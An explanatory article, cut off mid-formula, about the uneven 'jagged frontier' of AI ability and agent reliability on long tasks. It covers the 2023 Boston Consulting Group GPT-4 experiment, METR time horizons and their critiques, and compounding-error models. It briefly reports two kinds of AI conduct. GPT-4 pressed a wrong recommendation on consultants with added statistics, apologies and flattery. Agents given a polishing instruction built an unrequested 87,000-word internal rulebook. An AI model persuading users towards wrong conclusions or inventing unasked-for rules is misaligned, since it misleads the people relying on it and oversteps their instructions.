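# The jagged capability frontier and the unreliability of AI agents on long tasks

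## Uneven ability across tasks: the 2023 consulting experiment

AI systems can match experts on one task and fail on another that looks no harder to a person. Researchers call the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly the jagged frontier. AI systems also fail more often as tasks get longer. The idea of a jagged frontier was first applied to chatbots, which answer one message at a time, and now matters most for AI agents. An agent is a language model (the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools in a loop. It opens a file, runs a command, reads the result and takes the next action, sometimes for hours. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and the success rate is the share of runs that complete the task.

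Quite different kinds of failure can produce the same success rate. In the invented results below, one agent tries each of four tasks five times.

| Task | Time a skilled person needs | Results of five runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in a web page | 30 minutes | pass, pass, pass, pass, pass | 100% |
| Reconcile two lists of invoices | 30 minutes | fail, fail, fail, fail, fail | 0% |
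| Write a script that imports data | 30 minutes | pass, fail, pass, pass, fail | 60% |
| Build a complete import system | 8 hours | fail, fail, pass, fail, fail | 20% |

"Jagged" refers to variation between tasks. The bug and the invoices would each take a person half an hour, yet the agent fixes the bug every time and never reconciles the invoices. The import script shows variation between repeated runs, since the same agent passes three times and fails twice at the same job. Expanding the script into a complete system shows decline with task length. The work is of the same kind but sixteen times as long, and the success rate drops from 60% to 20%.

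Across the three half-hour tasks, the agent succeeds in 8 of 15 runs, or 53%. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether a second attempt is worth making. Retrying is worthwhile for the import script, because the chance of three failures in a row is 0.4³, or about 6%, if the runs are independent, although someone still has to recognise which script is good. More attempts at the invoices would probably not help. Five runs per task is also a very small sample, since three passes in five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

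The research organisation METR uses "time horizons" to track how success declines as tasks get longer, and OpenAI has seen success differ between kinds of research work. The experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name predates both and studied people who had a chatbot to help them.

### Shoes and clothing brands

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. *Organization Science* published a revised version under the same title in March 2026, with some numbers changed.

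The researchers worked with Boston Consulting Group, and 758 of its consultants completed the experiment. Everyone first did a baseline task without AI to measure individual skill. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to one of three conditions: no AI, access to OpenAI's GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or access to GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively. To motivate participants, the company rewarded honest effort with recognition that counted towards annual bonuses.

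In the experiment, 385 of the 758 consultants worked on a new shoe. In 90 minutes they did up to 18 tasks, such as listing ideas for an underserved market, dividing the market into segments, writing a press release, and drafting a memo to rally employees. In pretests, GPT-4 had produced useful answers to similar tasks from plain prompts, so the researchers counted the tasks as inside the frontier.

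The other 373 consultants received a single business case, adapted from the ones the firm uses in job interviews. The chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children, wants to know which brand to invest in to raise revenue. The consultants had a spreadsheet of financial data by brand, a file of interviews with company insiders, and an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words. The interviews contained details that changed the meaning of the figures in the seemingly complete spreadsheet. A careful reader would notice them and reach a different recommendation from the one GPT-4 gave when it received the instructions, the data and the interviews.

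| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last shoe task | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Quality of shoe answers (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Clothing case: correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Clothing case: time spent | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Clothing case: coherence of the note (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

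Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that, on the shoe tasks, consultants using AI completed 12.2% more tasks, took 25.1% less time and produced work of about 32% higher quality. The 2023 working paper reported a quality gain of more than 40%, with two human graders per answer; the journal version used three, all MBA students. Footwear designers who regraded all 18 answers found an even larger benefit, so the gain does not seem to result from lenient grading by business students. With GPT-4 as the grader, the gain was smaller, at 17% to 19%. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%.

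The clothing case went the other way. In their abstract Dell’Acqua and colleagues write that consultants with AI were "19% less likely" to find the correct solution, but their results section gives the fall in percentage points, and the arithmetic agrees. The two groups with GPT-4 together were right about 65% of the time, some 19 points below the 84.5% of the group without it. As a relative fall that is about 23%. (The 12.2% gain in completed shoe tasks, by contrast, really is relative; in points it is about ten.)

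Compared with consultants given GPT-4 alone, those who also received the prompting overview gave slightly better answers on the shoe task but were about ten percentage points less likely to answer the clothing case correctly. The evidence for this additional harm is weaker than the evidence for harm from GPT-4 itself, because the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level.

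### Why consultants followed the wrong answer

The consultants did this sort of analysis for a living, and five in six of their colleagues solved the case unaided, yet access to a tool they were free to ignore made them do worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues blame over-reliance. It is not obvious where GPT-4 stops being dependable, and its very good performance on neighbouring tasks encourages people to trust it on the one where it fails. The working paper more bluntly describes consultants who did badly with AI as having tended to "blindly adopt its output".

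Some of the measurements fit this account. Consultants with GPT-4 spent less time on the case. Graders who did not know the correct brand also gave these consultants' notes higher scores for clarity and persuasiveness, whether the notes were right or wrong. A consultant rereading such a draft would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

The direct evidence of copying is weaker than the phrase "blindly adopt" suggests. The researchers compared each submitted answer with the most similar reply in that consultant's GPT-4 log and counted the character edits needed to turn one into the other. On their scale, 1 is a verbatim copy and 0 means every character changed. The most common average score was about 0.87, which amounts to changing a few words. But they measured this only on the shoe tasks, where consultants who copied more got better grades. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also caution that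 a high score does not necessarily mean a consultant stopped exercising judgment, because the consultant might have refined GPT-4's reply over several prompts before pasting it in.

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a follow-up study, by some of the same researchers, of 72 consultants at the firm who did try to check GPT-4's recommendation on a clothing-brand case. Across 4,339 prompts, GPT-4 tended to respond to challenges by defending its original answer more strongly, first with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery but the same conclusion, and then with a wider mix of arguments. Some consultants who chose the wrong brand may therefore have questioned GPT-4 a good deal, but made the mistake of doing so in the chat instead of going back to the interviews. The study looked only at people who pushed back, so it doesn't show how many of the errors arose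 this way.

Other consultants did the analysis themselves. One in the original experiment worked out the recommendation without GPT-4 and then used it only to draft the memo. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this division of labour "Centaur" behaviour, though the working paper does not establish how much it helped.

### What a single chosen case can establish

The clothing case shows that GPT-4 made experienced professionals more likely to get at least one task wrong that they usually get right without it. The experiment provides almost no evidence of how common such tasks were in 2023, because the researchers built the case so that GPT-4 would err. They went through several versions, and they say in the working paper that such a task was difficult to design because the AI "proved surprisingly capable". A random sample of consulting work might have contained many such cases or hardly any. Dell’Acqua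 and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single task is an inherent limitation. They also note that their preregistration, the plan they filed before the experiment, did not include the idea of a jagged frontier.

The claim that the two kinds of work were similarly difficult is also weaker than it sounds, because it rests on the judgment of the people who designed the tasks. Graders scored the shoe answers from 1 to 10 but marked the clothing recommendation right or wrong, so the two cannot be compared on a common scale. The choice of scale matters because the clothing case would have looked like another success for GPT-4 if graders had judged only coherence.

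In 2023 the researchers described the frontier as a limit on what AI can do. The journal version describes it by how AI assistance affects people, improving their performance on some tasks and worsening it on others. The data support the later wording better, because every result comes from a consultant working with a chatbot. The 65% who got the clothing case right with GPT-4 include people who overruled it, and the researchers do not report how often GPT-4 alone would have named the correct brand. They also did not study repeated runs of the kind shown in the invented table above. The closest they came was putting the first shoe question to ChatGPT in 100 separate sessions, but they measured how similar the ideas were, not how often the answer succeeded. The ideas were very similar, more so than those of different people.

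For agents, the experiment is a well-documented example of how ability varies between tasks and a warning about supervision. It doesn't provide a failure rate that can be applied to an agent working alone, or evidence about long tasks, since the longest session lasted an hour and a half.

### Jaggedness in 2026

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, one of the study's co-authors, has kept revising the idea of a jagged frontier as models improved. In April 2025, Mollick suggested the name "Jagged AGI" for models that were superhuman in many areas but still so unreliable that people needed expertise to tell where they worked (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the November 2026 essay *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done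 on a computer, and judges Anthropic's newest models to be "almost" there. Mollick still considers them jagged, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations (false statements that sound plausible).

The unevenness that remains is harder to define. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick and other AI systems checked it and found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. When asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model wrote confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about the poem. It fixed each fault in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them itself. Mollick is unsure whether to call this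 a weakness of the model, a difference in taste or a failure to say clearly what was wanted.

That doubt is reasonable, because these are one user's trials, without a control group or a scoring rule. But they fit an explanation that Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy: ability rises most sharply on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, because developers can train models on the outcome of the check. No program checks whether a website about Auden is dull, so developers cannot train models on that in the same way. Another recent test is consistent with Mollick's trials. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

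The setting has changed as much as the errors. A consultant in 2023 read each GPT-4 reply before writing the next prompt, whereas *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026) describes a model that worked for up to a dozen hours on a specification several pages long. An early lapse of judgment can affect much of the work done in that time. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) that Mollick had Fable 5.2 lead a group of agents in building 3D worlds, and that they made 328 of uneven quality in two days. Mollick then told them to stop building new ones and polish what they had. Within days the number of new worlds had fallen from hundreds a day to about a dozen, as expected from the instruction, but the agents had also set up an internal bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook to carry out the polishing.

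## METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which METR has used since March 2025 to track how AI agents' success changes with task length. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance, and is always shorter.

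### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 automatically scored tasks from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules inferred only from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

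To get these times, METR timed paid professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. The human completion time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. Each agent then attempted every task about eight times, and each run counted as a pass or a fail.

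The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones, to the agent's results against the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t the human completion time, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is one half. A large b means that success collapses soon after the horizon, and a small b means a long, gentle decline.

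For example, METR first measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Putting P = 0.8, t = 25 and h = 137 into the formula gives (137/25)^b = 4, so b is about 0.8. GPT-5's predicted success rate is then about 66% on one-hour tasks and a little over 25% on eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Mollick's model worked for up to a dozen hours, but that does not show it had a 12-hour horizon. METR would also count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

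### Has the gap between 50% and 80% widened?

Solving the formula for P = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/b), so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 4^(1/b), which depends only on b. If a new model doubles h and leaves b unchanged, both horizons double. Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times in the models they tested, 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. The 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons.

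Even if the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays constant, agents reach 80% success at a given task length later than they reach 50%. At GPT-5's ratio of 5.5, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about two and a half doublings. That delay would be some 17 months if horizons double every seven months, or about nine months if they double every 3.6 months.

It is harder to say whether b has stayed the same in later models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's March 2026 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, METR, 2026) gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

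| Model | Tasks and fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | original tasks, corrected fit | 55 min | 20 min | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | original tasks, first published fit | 137 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | enlarged task set, corrected fit | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | enlarged task set, same b for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | about 5 |

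On METR's standard fit, then, the ratio has grown from under three to about ten. (GPT-5 is not quite comparable with the others. Until March 2026 METR's fitting procedure contained a penalty that made every curve too shallow, and removing it would probably bring GPT-5's ratio down.)

Barry's analysis gives good reasons to doubt that the change is real. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail even those. When an agent passes 90% of tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9%, the fitted curve becomes shallower everywhere, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this made its performance strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

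Barry also fitted a single slope, b, to all the models, which forces the ratio to be the same for each. This version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative Barry tried, including the standard fit. That means a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information, though it doesn't prove that the ratio has stayed constant. Adjusting for errors in the human times also lowers Opus 4.6's ratio to about six. The evidence for a widening gap is therefore weak. The failures on easy tasks did happen, though, and they matter to anyone who gives an agent a ten-minute job, even if the agent's horizon is 12 hours.

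### Different tasks or different runs?

METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The runs all agreed on about two thirds of these tasks. If each task had been a coin flip, six runs (the number METR now launches per task) would all have agreed on only about 3% of them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency for runs to agree across 26 models and 228 tasks. In 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, every run had the same result. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and the fitted curve gave the right chance of success for each task. That 60% is already high because many tasks are far too easy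 or far too hard for a given model.

Much of the gap between the two horizons must therefore come from differences between tasks. GPT-5 can do a larger share of 25-minute tasks than of two-hour tasks every time, but a task's length alone is not enough to tell whether it is one of them. The division into thirds is imprecise, since an agent with a true success rate of 80% passes six runs in a row about a quarter of the time. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" passed therefore probably belong with the mixed ones. Differences between tasks may not explain the whole gap. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers another explanation, a constant risk of failure per minute of task length.

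### Why there is no 99% horizon

An 80% success rate is far too low for many uses. The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish such numbers because they would come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, in the region where Barry found that it fits badly.

The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. As Kwa of METR (2026) explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, the curve has only two parameters, so better results on very hard tasks can make it shallower and lower the 80% horizon. Kwa calls the 80% figure something of an afterthought. To measure a 99% horizon directly, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, and an agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three of them. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken,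 a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That may be right, but both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so their similar trends are limited evidence about horizons at success rates near 100%.

### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The horizons of two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days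 to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed of progress depends on which tasks are in the set.

The enlarged task set soon became too easy as well. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. When an agent passes most of the long tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and the set had no tasks longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are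 unreliable.

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The new task set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

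The update also includes work that is hard to score automatically, on which the models did much worse. MIT Technology Review described two such tasks, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

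These results reflect the kind of work more than its length. A model can complete a week of programming and still fail to design one useful evaluation, so a single time horizon cannot summarise what it can do. The pattern also fits Karpathy's point about verifiable tasks. METR's original tasks were all verifiable, so the smooth exponential trend in its famous chart was measured only on such tasks.

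### What critics dispute

One criticism is that few tasks support each point on the chart. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range where the original set contained only 14 tasks. The task topics were also public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter on the post replied that individual measurements are noisy but the exponential trend is hard to dispute, since it covers six years and also appears in other datasets. Kwa also defends the long-run slope rather than the individual measurements. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa writes "I really have no idea" whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The slope draws on horizons from about two seconds for GPT-2 to several hours for recent models,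 so an error of a factor of two at any one point changes it little.

The human times are also a weak point. Barry estimates that four in five of METR's guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalysed the results with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR had left those attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had tended to get the harder tasks, a bias that could also change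 the doubling time.

Witkin (2026), in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR drew its human testers from a small and biased sample of its peers. METR accepts much of the point about realism. Its tasks come with complete instructions and need no background knowledge, whereas most jobs depend on context and other people. When Kwa and colleagues used real changes to METR's own software as tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer two hours but might take an insider only minutes. Agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those set in a changing environment, but improved on them at a similar rate. Horizons can be very different in other domains, and METR found them 40 to 100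 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that workplace data from OpenAI and Google also imply far shorter horizons than METR's trend.

Nguyen and Fithian accept the tasks and the human times for the sake of argument but question the curve METR fits to them. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that can follow bends in the data, and fitted one shape to all the models. They found that difficulty was almost flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

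The spline predicted unseen results better than METR's method, mostly for GPT-4-era models. The two methods nearly agree on the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. Kwa had written in January that a spline would be preferable, but thought there were too few tasks to fit one. Barry's attempt with a separate spline for each model had not done better than the simpler curve, and sharing one spline across models seems to have solved the problem. The result matters for the November update because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little real improvement.

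The sharpest disagreement is about the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, built a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The 80% horizon can then mean either the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The second is what matters to someone delegating work, and it is much shorter because a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

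Kwa answered in the comments that METR's curve already pools all tasks of a given length, so it is closer to the second meaning, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR had computed the first. Their figures still differed widely. For the model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss estimated about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes for random ones. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician guessed that Moss's model had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Moss replied that with so little data on human times, any estimate of the 80% horizon depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

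## How errors accumulate over many steps

METR's curves show that success falls as tasks get longer, but they don't show why. A common explanation is compounding errors. A long task has many steps, each step carries some chance of a mistake, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result.

In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, and errors are never repaired. The probability that all n steps succeed is then pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p), so this agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps.

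| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

People often use this formula to argue for pessimism, as AI researcher Yann LeCun did in his 2023 slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful lesson from it, that halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete. If an agent's per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the second gain is half the first, but the agent's 50% point moves from 69 steps to 138 and then 277. Time horizons can therefore grow exponentially even while gains on short tests shrink.

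### A constant risk per minute

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* measures their length in minutes of human time. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of a task, given that none has happened yet. If this rate is constant, the chance of success decays exponentially with task length, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

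This model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. Ord estimated that if horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99% success at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%.

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 99% horizon of two minutes. METR's published 80% horizon was only 25 minutes.

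A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a wider gap like this even if the hazard rate is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. At 20 minutes it succeeds on 63% of the hard tasks and 97% of the easy ones, which averages 80%. At 90 minutes it succeeds on 12.5% and 88%, which averages 50%. The 50% horizon is therefore 4.5 times the 80% horizon, compared with 3.1 times for a single half-life. The average falls quickly at first because the agent soon fails most of the hard tasks, then more slowly because it still succeeds on most of the easy ones. GPT-5 showed this kind of difference between tasks, always passing some tasks of about two hours and always failing others.

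### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

To explain the gap, Hamilton (2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate and refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, P = exp(−(t/λ)^k), in which λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. That would mean that an agent's risk of failing at any given moment falls as it gets further into a task, and that the risk falls more steeply for people, perhaps because they correct their mistakes better.

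This persuaded Ord to give up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's, since each was the better fit for seven models. The two curves also disagree about short tasks. Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's, and Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

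Even the falling hazard may be an artifact of pooling tasks. In the mixed example above, the hazard is constant within every task, but it appears to fall in the pooled results because the long tasks that the agent completes are nearly all easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any METR curve whose steepness, b, is 1 or less could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one. No amount of data on the pooled curve can distinguish these cases.

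Under some assumptions, repeated runs of the same task can reveal whether the hazard, or rate of failure, changes during the task. If a task of length t has a constant hazard z, one run succeeds with probability exp(−zt), and two runs both succeed with probability exp(−2zt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. So if hazards are constant, two runs should both succeed on one-hour tasks as often as one run succeeds on two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls during tasks, one run should match that success rate on tasks longer than two hours, and if it rises, on tasks shorter than two hours.

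Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found that it did not show a falling hazard for any model. For the typical frontier model, the matching length was only about 80 to 86 minutes, which suggests a rising hazard. In METR's older data, the results ruled out a constant or falling average hazard for all five frontier models, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. The newer data are less clear. The main analysis ruled out a constant or falling average hazard for nine of ten frontier models, but did not rule it out for any of the ten when Zhao kept only tasks on which METR had timed people.

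The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR never observes one task at two lengths, so its data cannot confirm this. Each minute of a longer task may be harder for AI, even if errors do not build up during a run.

Zhao's analysis also makes GPT-5's short 80% horizon less puzzling. In place of METR's original, overly shallow curve, Zhao's fit gives GPT-5 a steepness of 1.11, which puts the 80% horizon at 0.29 of the 50% horizon, close to the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. Much of the difference between 44 and 25 minutes may therefore come from the fitting method. (A steepness above 1 is slightly too high for any mix of constant-hazard tasks, but Zhao gives no margin of error for it.)

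### One task at many lengths

Sinha and colleagues varied the length of a single task, a kind of experiment that METR's data cannot replace. Their prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge and never has to decide what to do next, so the task isolates execution from planning.

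The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that many failures, far above the rate on the first word. Accuracy on individual turns did get worse as runs went on.

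Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, so the length of the record alone barely reduced their accuracy. But the more errors the researchers inserted, the more new errors these models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

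Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier errors on later answers. Qwen3 models trained to reason first were about as accurate on turn 100 whether every earlier answer was wrong or every one was right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. For models that did not reason, deleting old turns from the record also helped. Telling models to check their previous total was much less useful, because the checks used up the context window and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

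Reasoning also let models add much longer lists of numbers in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. The table gives the longest list that each of four reasoning models from 2025 summed correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
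| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. That rate does not carry over to agent work, where steps vary in difficulty and the agent must choose them. Self-conditioning may matter there too. When Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks, they judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, for example an agent repeating a search that had already failed. But judging such runs is subjective, and the experiment gives no reason to expect self-conditioning in models that reason first. Self-conditioning is therefore not an obvious explanation for the rising hazard that Zhao found, since two of the five frontier models in the older data, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, reason before they act.

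### When errors can be repaired

The pⁿ model also assumes that no error is ever repaired, and this assumption matters even more. Suppose checks catch 90% of an agent's mistakes and the agent then corrects them. If it gets 99% of steps right before corrections, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, even though the agent itself has not improved.

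*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that, on ordinary answers, got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. At that error rate, the model on its own would have had an even chance of getting through about 700 moves without a mistake.

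They gave every move to a separate agent, which saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Several agents answered independently for each move, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, an answer that needs a lead of k votes is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k)

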